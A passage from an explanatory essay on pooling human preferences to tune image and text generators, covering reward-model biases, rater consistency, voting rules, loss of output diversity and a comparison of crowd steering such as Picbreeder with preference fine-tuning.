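$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}\big[K(\varepsilon_t)+\lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,x),x)\big].$$

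Here $G(\varepsilon,x)$ is the picture for prompt $x$, $R$ is its score, $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward, and $K$ restrains the noise. With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points when the prompt was for a picture of a woman and 7 when it was for a picture of a man.

To test for racial bias, they used prompts that didn't mention race, such as one asking for a doctor at work, and chose starting noise that produced an Asian, Black or Latino person. Averaged over the three groups, these shares of the pictures showed someone whom a classifier labelled White after optimisation:

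| Score that the software raised | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| LAION aesthetic model | 20% |
| Fine detail only | 20% |

The last score rewards fine detail and uses no training data, so about a fifth of the pictures change even without a learned preference. HPS and ImageReward strongly shift the pictures towards White faces, while PickScore and the LAION model barely differ from the comparison score. The classifier relies on CLIP, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

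A model can learn to favour White faces even when raters agree on every comparison, if the better-made pictures in the dataset more often show White people. Asking the raters again would not reveal the bias, so developers also need audits like this one.

### PRISM and the steadiness of preferences about text

The PRISM dataset records who gave each rating. In 2023, its 1,500 participants from 75 countries completed a survey about themselves and wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted AI to behave. They then talked to 21 language models and rated up to four answers to each opening message, using a slider that scored answers from 1 to 100 without showing the number. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. The British and American samples, each of 300 people, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample leaned towards White, Western and English-speaking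 people.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants two years later. After rereading their original statements, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Their ratings look much less steady. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median PRISM rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs with similar prompts. Some of these differences may be deliberate, because similar prompts aren't identical. In the follow-up, though, people who both rated and ranked the same four models in one trial gave their top rating and top rank to the same model only 69% of the time.

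Kirk and colleagues also tuned two models on the pooled PRISM data, one of which learned a profile for each participant. In a blind choice between four opening answers, participants picked the model with profiles 31.8% of the time, the tuned model without profiles 28.5% and the untuned model 22.0%. Most of the gain over the untuned model therefore came from pooling a diverse set of ratings. This supports pooling for ordinary chat, although about 45 ratings per person may have been too few to learn good profiles.

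Much disagreement still has an identifiable cause. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) developed its list of causes from 200 examples in two preference datasets. Raters wanted different lengths or layouts, had different personal tastes, or disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. These differences aren't mistakes, but a rater who has a reason for an answer may still not give it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had called an answer only slightly better. The sample is tiny, but it shows why an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with themselves. This also applies to the 80% agreement between participants in OpenAI's survey and a model that ranked answers by the Model Spec.

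### Between persons, between groups and over time

Researchers who study taste in art and faces have people rate the same items twice, then divide the variance in the ratings among items, people, sessions and their combinations, as *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* does. The private share of lasting taste is

$$b=\frac{V_{\text{person}\times\text{item}}}{V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{person}\times\text{item}}}.$$

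$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much items differ in general appeal, and $V_{\text{person}\times\text{item}}$ measures how much particular people consistently like particular items more or less than others do. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, the private share ranged from 59% for speech addressed to infants to 75% for speech addressed to adults. People's first and second ratings correlated at only 0.49, so ratings can contain a lot of both error and private taste.

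How much raters agree with one another, and with themselves, depends on what they are judging. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that when people judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with other people's ratings and 0.87 with their own when they rated the same faces again. For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62. For beauty, *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites agreement scores of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks.

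*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analysed ratings from 553 people who had each rated at least 100 artworks. The residual, which can include both private taste and error, made up 62% of the variance, compared with 46% for a set of photographs. People's preferences for abstract over figurative art correlated at 0.96 between two halves of the artworks, so this difference between people is not error. A filter that scores every abstract painting below 6 favours the people who prefer figurative art.

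People's own ratings also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated some pictures after six months and agreed only moderately with their earlier scores, usually differing by one step. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) found that people's ratings fluctuated over time by more than its system's prediction error. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral judgements were less stable on difficult cases, where they also agreed less with one another. Disagreement about a hard case may therefore partly reflect uncertainty within each person.

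Demographic group explains little of the difference between raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets of judgements about harmful content. Adding demographic details such as age, gender and ethnicity to the analysis reduced the variance between raters by about 5% on average, as did adding cultural zones, which group countries partly by values reported in surveys.

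Cultural groups can still matter a lot for particular items. For about 10% of items, a majority in exactly one of four broad cultural groups probably considered the item unsafe. All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values thought one comment attacking the Catholic Church was harmful, but none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expressive values did. The 10% figure may be too high because the rule can flag an item when two of three raters in one group object and none of three in another do. A stricter threshold gives about 3%.

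Small differences can also reorder models of similar quality. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found more uniform preferences. People chose the answer revised to reduce risk 67% of the time, with no significant evidence that location, language or experience meaningfully changed the overall preference.

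*On the Role of Individual Differences* (2025) found that people's scores for pictures differed most by education, then by experience with photography or art. Quotas for age and gender would therefore not fully correct for a pool of hobby photographers. Hiring experts doesn't remove disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one expert gave 92% of a chatbot's mental-health answers a 2 out of 5 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

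### Reweighting the harbour sample

Suppose half of the people in the harbour sample are hobby photographers, 70% of whom prefer photographs, compared with 40% of everyone else. If hobby photographers make up a share $h$ of the population, the support for photographs is

$$0.7h+0.4(1-h)=0.4+0.3h.$$

| Hobby photographers | Prefer photograph | Majority's choice | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | photograph | photograph |
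| 50% | 55% | photograph | watercolour |
| 33% | 50% | tie | watercolour |
| 10% | 43% | watercolour | watercolour |

The photograph option stops being the majority's choice once hobby photographers make up less than a third of the population, even though nobody has changed their mind. The Borda count is less sensitive here, because the photograph option wins under it only with more than two thirds of the population.

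Random error, by contrast, shrinks the 55% majority to 53% if everyone answers wrongly a fifth of the time, but photograph keeps its majority however many comparisons one collects. If only the people who prefer photograph make errors at that rate, its share falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% and it loses. Differences in care therefore act like unequal voting weights. Small samples add uncertainty too. With 18 randomly chosen raters, the 95% margin of error around 55% is about 23 percentage points in either direction.

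Developers can reweight ratings only by characteristics they have recorded, and only among people they have recruited. Simulated raters are not yet a good substitute for people who were not recruited. The language models that Saakyan and colleagues tested did not reliably predict the judgements of different cultural groups. When Kirk and colleagues showed GPT-4o a participant's profile and actual conversations, it identified the participant's favourite of four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that judge pictures and found that giving them information about a person's identity often made bias worse.

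### Who belongs to the public

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) distinguishes users of AI, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. These groups can hold very different views. Dai cites polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Paid studies attract people willing to work for the fee, often no more than $10 an hour, and it is unclear how that affects their answers. Volunteers such as Botto's voters have an unusual interest in the results.

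Users have the strongest claim to choose a default style, because they have to live with it. But counting only current users can entrench a bad default. If the harbour always comes out as a photograph and 40% of the watercolour fans stop using the generator, photograph fans become 55/(55 + 27) = 67% of those who remain, and photograph would then win even the Borda count.

Image generators also affect people who don't use them. Many of the pictures that LAION's model rated above 6.5 came from sites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work. Women may appear in sexualised pictures that somebody else requested. These people have a stronger claim to a say in what a generator may do with their work or likeness than in whether it depicts harbours in watercolour.

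Caldas Vianna wants ratings from people in the Global South, from marginalised cultures and from those who don't use generative systems or even computers. This would address the narrow recruitment, but averaging everyone's answers could still hide minority tastes. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more marginalised people's pictures in training data can make harm worse. They would rather stop looking for a universal beauty score and use measures named for the quality they capture, such as photorealism. Developers would still need to decide how much photorealism the default should have, but they could no longer present that choice as a neutral measure of quality.

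### What result would settle the matter

Developers could ask a representative sample of the relevant public to make the same comparisons twice for a given kind of question, several weeks apart and without seeing their earlier answers. If two people agree 73% of the time, and each person also matches their own earlier answers 73% of the time, error explains the disagreement and pooling is sound. If people match their own answers 90% of the time instead, the ratio of agreement between people to self-agreement, both corrected for chance, is 0.46/0.80 = 0.58. A lasting split of about 88 to 12 on every pair would give the same ratio. By pooling, developers would then favor one group over another, and they would have to defend their voting rule or offer more than one answer.

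If self-agreement is close to 50%, people have no settled preferences that a voting rule could combine, and developers could reasonably choose whichever default is cheapest or easiest to change. If it is in between, they should check whether the people who changed their answers had felt strongly about them. A real change of mind also lowers self-agreement, so it helps to repeat some comparisons after an hour as well as after several weeks.

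This test can't settle questions of fact or harm, since people can consistently agree on something false or unfair. Developers need to check those answers against evidence and ask the people who would be harmed. For disputes about values, developers could also show half of the participants the other side's reasons before the second round. If only those participants move closer together, the case for discussing principles first becomes much stronger.

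## Does combining tastes make outputs alike?

Critics of pooling often complain that it makes everything a generator produces look or sound the same. In the broad sense, preference collapse occurs when a tuned model's outputs concentrate on a few favoured kinds more than people's preferences support. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the extreme case, in which the tuned model practically ignores what minorities prefer.

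Combining tastes is only one possible reason that outputs become alike. Fitting one model to everyone's pooled preferences ranks outputs by Borda count, which favours compromises. Tuning can exaggerate small differences in score. Raters may also prefer whatever is familiar, and no voting rule would correct that. These causes need different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

### How tuning magnifies a small lead

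In the harbour example, the pooled fit scores watercolour at 1.52, photograph at 0.99 and neon at 0. Ideal tuning multiplies each style's original probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales. If the three styles start out equally likely, the strength of tuning makes this difference:

| $\beta$ | Watercolour | Photograph | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
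| 2 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.5% | almost none |

Watercolour makes up 93% of the pictures at $\beta=5$, although only 45% of people rank it first. The scores are the same in every row, but the ratio of watercolours to photographs is $e^{0.53\beta}$, which grows from 1.7 at $\beta=1$ to 14 at $\beta=5$ and 200 at $\beta=10$.

The aggregation rule determines which style dominates, but with strong tuning some style would dominate under almost any rule. If photographs had led by 0.53 instead, they would have crowded out watercolours at the same rate. Tuning to one person's profile can narrow outputs just as much, even though it doesn't combine anyone's tastes. The rule probably matters more across prompts. If the same compromise style leads for harbours, weddings and bicycles, strong tuning gives all three the same look.

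### What the starting model adds

The result also depends on the generator's original probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues show that these can distort it even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose there are only two styles and the scores match the 55–45 split exactly. If the untuned generator makes photographs 90% of the time, then with $\beta=1$ the tuned one makes them

$$\frac{0.9\times0.55}{0.9\times0.55+0.1\times0.45}=92\%$$

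of the time. The 45% who prefer watercolours get them in 8% of pictures. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in the ideal case, tuning raises an output's probability most, relative to where it started, if it has the highest Borda score. An output that started out very rare can still be rare afterwards.

To see how lopsided real models are before tuning, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from the language model Llama-2-7B. The untuned model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model split its preference more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word lowers a text's probability. This makes the problem look worse than it is for users, who care about kinds of answer rather than exact wording, since many improbable texts may express the same common view.

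Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability widely:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The solution is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so it does not depend on the starting model. With two styles, it gives exactly 55% photographs and 45% watercolours. With three, it gives 12% neon pictures, although nobody ranks neon first, because the method matches the reward model, which fits this population badly.

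The method worked very badly when applied directly to text with one small model, OPT-1.3B. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48. The bonus spreads probability over all possible strings of words, most of which are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied it only to texts that already had a reasonably high probability under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

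This experiment isolates the effect of the tuning objective, since both methods used the same reward model. It doesn't show that people would notice more variety or like it. The repaired version also uses the starting model to filter for sensible text, so it may not protect an unusual but good answer.

### Raters' liking for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the ratings themselves. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, a reward model learns their bias along with their judgement of quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure how typical a text is by its probability under an untuned language model, and write the learned score as

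$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\text{a remainder},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model, and leaving out the remainder, gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes common outputs more common, even among outputs of equal quality. Suppose an untuned generator makes 60% photographs, 30% watercolours and 10% neon pictures, all equally good, and $\alpha=0.5$. Tuning raises the share of photographs to 70% with $\beta=1$ and to 92% with $\beta=5$. Photographs gain because the untuned generator already made them most often and the raters prefer typical outputs.

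To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one untuned model and 0.65 with another.

The correlation is convincing, but equally correct answers can differ in other ways. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more typical and more helpful than a muddled one, so $\alpha$ may partly measure real quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Measuring how much the bias reduces variety would require tuning the same model twice, once with typicality removed from the scores.

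### The stage at which variety disappears

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested one family of models at successive stages of training, which helps show when diversity is lost. They had each version continue poems and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between its continuations. The untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation.

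About 70% of the total loss therefore happened before the model had learned from any comparisons. The preference stage then roughly halved the remaining variety. That is a large effect, but it combines all the suspected causes, because this stage introduces the comparisons, the pooling method and the strength of tuning together.

Other results disagree about the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results, reporting that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency either way. Outputs can be more alike or more varied than the target texts, depending on the model and the data, and further fine-tuning can correct both.

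The collapse can also occur when taste has little to do with the choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should all have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the favoured option led by over 14 units of log-probability, which means odds of more than a million to one. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, so some sameness may be a side effect of learning to give one definite answer.

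### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, selected 100, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. To compare answers, they turned each one into a vector representing its meaning and scored how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction.

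In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Offering several companies' models may therefore not restore variety.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter one from pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. The models do repeat themselves, but much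 less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The most quoted example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a new test with 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, while the rest included many less common comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the high share might accurately reflect human writing. Checking this requires human answers to the same request. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

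Neither study identifies a cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination with text from other models as possible reasons for the similarity between different companies' models. Pooling could contribute if different companies' raters have similar tastes, but the experiment didn't vary the raters or the voting rule.

For pictures, the 2026 experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues comes closer to isolating a cause. Because they left the generator unchanged, retraining can't explain why raising the HPS score produced so many more White faces than raising a score for fine detail. The difference must come from the learned score, though the experiment doesn't show how it came to favour those faces.

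### Tastes that the candidates never reveal

Similar outputs can also stop developers from finding out what people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to express different values. For example, someone grieving might get a religious reply, a secular one, or a balance of the two. The fourth was a model's default answer.

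People in every country varied widely in the values they chose. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. Only 41% of the American participants' scores fell in that range.

The study design explains part of the contrast. People chose among answers selected to differ widely, while models wrote answers without that constraint. Each person's score was also based on far fewer prompts than each model's, so careless choices would spread people's scores out more. Neither difference explains why all the models leaned the same way.

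The researchers next examined sets of four answers sampled independently from one model, which is how developers usually produce answers for people to compare. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Someone who wants such an answer can't choose it from the other sets, so her rating of those sets records a preference about something else.

The harbour generator would have this problem after strong tuning. When the three styles are equally common, two thirds of random pairs compare different styles, but at $\beta=5$ only about 12% do. If developers collect their next comparisons from the tuned generator, most raters will choose between two watercolours, and the preference for photographs will barely show up in the data.

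Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which makes each candidate answer less likely to resemble the others in its set. They do this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then tested whether models could learn to favour particular values from each kind of data. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers beat the originals only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets from one model won about 70% to 90% of the time.

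A language model judged which answers fitted each value, both to label the training data and to score the results. The test therefore isolates the effect of the candidates, but it doesn't show how well the models would learn from people's own choices. To study that, the researchers released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinions of the same answers differ.

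### When losing variety is an improvement

Defenders of tuning can argue that much of the lost variety wasn't worth having. An untuned generator that sometimes draws hands with seven fingers is more varied than one that never does. The diversity scores for the poems don't separate new ideas from rambling continuations, so some of the drop from 45.4% may be an improvement. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu's work also found that after tuning, 40% to 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA test had answers that all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so agreement is desirable if the shared answer is true.

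The reply works less well for open-ended requests. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a model wrote three stories from the same opening words, and in all three a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving a cold bed behind. Each story is fine on its own, but a reader who asked for three would be disappointed to find them so alike.

Jiang and colleagues tried to test whether reward models treat equally good answers equally. They had 25 people judge each answer and found that the models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human ratings when the answers were of similar quality. This fits the idea that tuning magnifies differences that hardly matter to people, but correlations usually fall when the items compared are nearly equal, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test would be to have people mark which of the untuned model's outputs are acceptable, then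 count how many kinds of acceptable output disappear after tuning.

### The price of getting variety back

The easiest remedies change how a trained model picks its words. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research finding that raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, increases novelty only slightly and incoherence more. Random variation similarly damaged well-made loops in DarwinTunes.

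Verbalized sampling instead asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities. Asked for one joke, a tuned model gives its most typical joke. Asked for a set, it gives a typical set, which contains different jokes. In a human evaluation, 30 people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
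|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list provides nearly all the benefit. The simplest version of the method made the writing somewhat worse, though less so in larger models, where more elaborate versions improved it. However, another language model judged the quality, and such judges may undervalue unusual writing.

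The method recovers what the model learned before tuning, which may not be what people want. When the researchers asked for US states, the stated probabilities roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. A picture generator that did the same for harbours would reproduce the mix of styles in its training data, not the 55–45 split.

Rewording the request can also make answers more varied, as when Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest wordings they tried, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't assign to any single idea rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the answers were any better.

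Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including DivPO, which favours rare but good answers when selecting training examples, and CRPO, which adds novelty and surprise to the reward. A reward for novelty will sometimes favour a worse answer because it is unusual, so developers have to decide how much quality to give up for novelty.

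The simplest change is gentler tuning. In the harbour table, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 1 raises the share of photographs from 7% to 33%, but it also brings back neon, which everyone ranks below watercolour. An ensemble with one version of the generator for each group avoids this trade-off, because even very strong tuning then removes the neon and keeps both photographs and watercolours.

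## Steering by a crowd compared with fine-tuning on pooled preferences

Crowd steering can mean either a vote that binds everybody or many separate branches. These two differ from each other about as much as either differs from fine-tuning on pooled preferences, so a comparison needs to apply all three procedures to the same people.

### The harbour under three procedures

Suppose all the harbour users take part and answer according to their rankings.

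- Repeated vote: in each round everyone picks a favourite among new pictures in the three styles, and the system produces the winner. Photograph wins every round by 55 to 45.
- Branching: each person continues from a picture she likes and leaves the rest alone. The 55% develop photographs and the 45% develop watercolours.
- Strong tuning on pooled comparisons: with $\beta=5$, the generator makes 93% watercolours and 7% photographs.

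Voting favours photographs here and tuning favours watercolours because the two methods use different counting rules. The ballot records only first choices, so it doesn't show that nobody ranks watercolour last. If the crowd used a Borda count each round, watercolour would win every time. Tuning would favour photographs if developers reduced the comparisons to majority labels before fitting the reward model.

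The losing style disappears under a vote because each round has only one winner, and under strong tuning because a small lead in score becomes a large lead in output. Branching keeps both styles because it never weighs one group's support against the other's. For example, a line of watercolours continues as long as one person wants to work on it.

The result also depends on the size of the crowd. Among five randomly chosen users, the majority prefers watercolour 41% of the time. If the winning picture is the only parent of the next round's pictures, that first vote could remove photographs for good. Even 247 random voters, Botto's average turnout in 2024, would choose watercolour about 6% of the time. With branching, a crowd of five loses the watercolours only if all five prefer photographs, which happens 5% of the time.

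### How far a judgement reaches

Steering selects an output, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the experiment by Hall and Yaman, people's ratings changed only the lists of numbers that the generator turned into pictures. Because the generator stayed the same, a crowd that evolved an excellent picture of a harbour would not have helped the next user get a better picture of a wedding.

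Fine-tuning extends people's judgements to prompts for which nobody has compared pictures. Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL on roughly 850,000 comparisons, and its pictures also improved for a standard set of test prompts. But tuning can also apply a preference where it doesn't fit. If raters like harbours with vivid skies, the tuned generator may also put vivid skies in pictures of funerals.

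Picbreeder is a partial exception, because a user who selects an image there also selects the weights of the small network that draws it. But that network draws only that image, so the user has seen its entire output, whereas no one has seen everything a large generator can produce.

The difference in reach affects how many human judgements each method needs. Picbreeder's users made about 21 selections for every image they published, and Hall and Yaman's single run with human raters took 1,875 ratings. At that rate, 850,000 judgements would be enough for about 450 runs, so steering each prompt separately is impractical for a generator that has to serve thousands of them. The comparison is rough because these projects might have worked with fewer judgements, and because rating a picture takes a different amount of effort from choosing between two.

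### Who sees the effect, and who takes part

A Picbreeder user who dislikes a new batch can go back a generation or ask for another batch. Secretan and colleagues also gave users a slider for the size of the changes and a viewer for altering the network behind an image and watching the result.

People who supply comparisons for a reward model usually don't see the effect of their answers, so the software can keep raising a score after a person would have stopped. Maerten and colleagues report that optimising pictures with existing approaches made them oversaturated and generic, and that people systematically preferred the photorealistic pictures made with the study's own scorer. Their experiment changed the prompts, not the model's weights, so it shows a danger of trusting a pooled score without human supervision, whether or not developers use it for fine-tuning.

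Steering depends on people who keep coming back, which limits who takes part. For example, Picbreeder's own researchers made 827 of the roughly 7,500 images on the site. Someone who supplies comparisons can answer a dozen questions and leave, so developers can more easily use a random sample of the public. They often haven't, though. Only about 40 contractors ranked answers for OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3. A developer could also pay a representative panel to steer, but its members would have to be available for every round.

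### Early choices and the search for a known image

The order of people's judgements matters a great deal in steering. In breeding, each choice determines which pictures can appear next. One of Picbreeder's best-known images, a skull, took 74 generations, and the people who selected its ancestors, which look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, were not looking for a skull. When developers instead fit scores to a fixed set of comparisons, shuffling the records makes no difference in the ideal case, although the result still depends on the generator they started with.

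Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether software could find such images again if it had them as targets. They kept Picbreeder's breeding software but replaced the user with a score. The software compared each candidate with the target at 128 × 128 points, using the grey level of each point and the change between neighbouring points. A difference between a candidate's value $c$ and the target's value $t$ counted as

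$$d(c,t)=1-e^{-5|c-t|},$$

and candidates with a lower average difference scored higher. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
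| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The people who bred the skull chose from about 1,100 images. A full automatic run went through 4.5 million without finding it. For the two simplest targets, the successful networks had on average about three times as many nodes as the originals. The one network that reached the eye had 18 nodes, compared with 10 in the original.

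Woolley and Stanley blame the scoring by resemblance, and add that a more accurate measure would be worse because it would reject the dish even more firmly. Their formula may have added another problem. Halving the largest possible difference, from 1 to 0.5, lowers $d$ only from 0.99 to 0.92, while removing a difference of 0.1 lowers it by 0.39. The search therefore gains more from perfecting one patch than from getting the whole image roughly right, which could partly explain the oversized networks.

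The comparison is also uneven, because the skull is one of thousands of images that users happened to find, and finding one particular image is much harder than finding any interesting one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that people who come to Picbreeder with a target in mind often find it frustrating, and that re-evolving the skull by hand is virtually impossible. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for searching without a fixed target than for using people instead of software. Someone who types "a harbour at dawn" has a loose target, so the advantage may not apply to her.

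### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, can reproduce the skull by repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull's Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it to output the skull image's colour at every point. The trained network's image was effectively identical to the original.

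Drawing each neuron's output as a picture shows how the two networks differ inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The pictures from the trained network are disorganised, and their two sides match only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the image in ways that make no sense.

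Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the second kind fractured and entangled. They found the same contrast for two more Picbreeder images, including a butterfly that *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) later used to explain the distinction.

Kumar and colleagues trace the skull's organisation to its history. Symmetry appeared in its ancestors between generations 20 and 36, well before any of them looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Dependence on early choices can therefore be an advantage, although a poor early choice could presumably become just as entrenched.

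They explicitly do not claim that Picbreeder's search method is better. The two methods differ in several ways at once, because Picbreeder relied on human choices, had no fixed target, and used networks that started small and grew. Woolley and Stanley's automatic runs also grew their networks and still produced bloated ones, which suggests that the lack of a fixed target matters more than the growth. However, the comparison covers only three images, all of which were among the site's successes.

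Neither experiment tests preference fine-tuning, since neither involves people comparing two outputs, a reward model, or any disagreement to resolve. Both build small networks to copy one finished image, whereas preference tuning adjusts a large generator that can already make many good images. The studies give a reason to examine what tuning does inside a generator, but they aren't evidence that it causes the same disorder.

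### Undoing a change

Picbreeder keeps every published image, so a user who regrets a branch can return to its parent. A shared vote is harder to undo when the system discards the losing pictures, as the Living Image Project and Botto both did.

Developers can restore a generator's saved weights, but that undoes every change, including the improvements. To restore the old harbours and keep the better weddings, they have to tune again. Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied a small version of this problem in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks that draw the skull to open its mouth, using only part of the image, and then trained them to close it again.

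After 30 such cycles, the Picbreeder network still drew the rest of the face properly. Networks that had learned the skull by gradient descent had damaged the rest of the face, although they were never trained to change it. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, every kind of network deteriorated badly. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made the damage worse.

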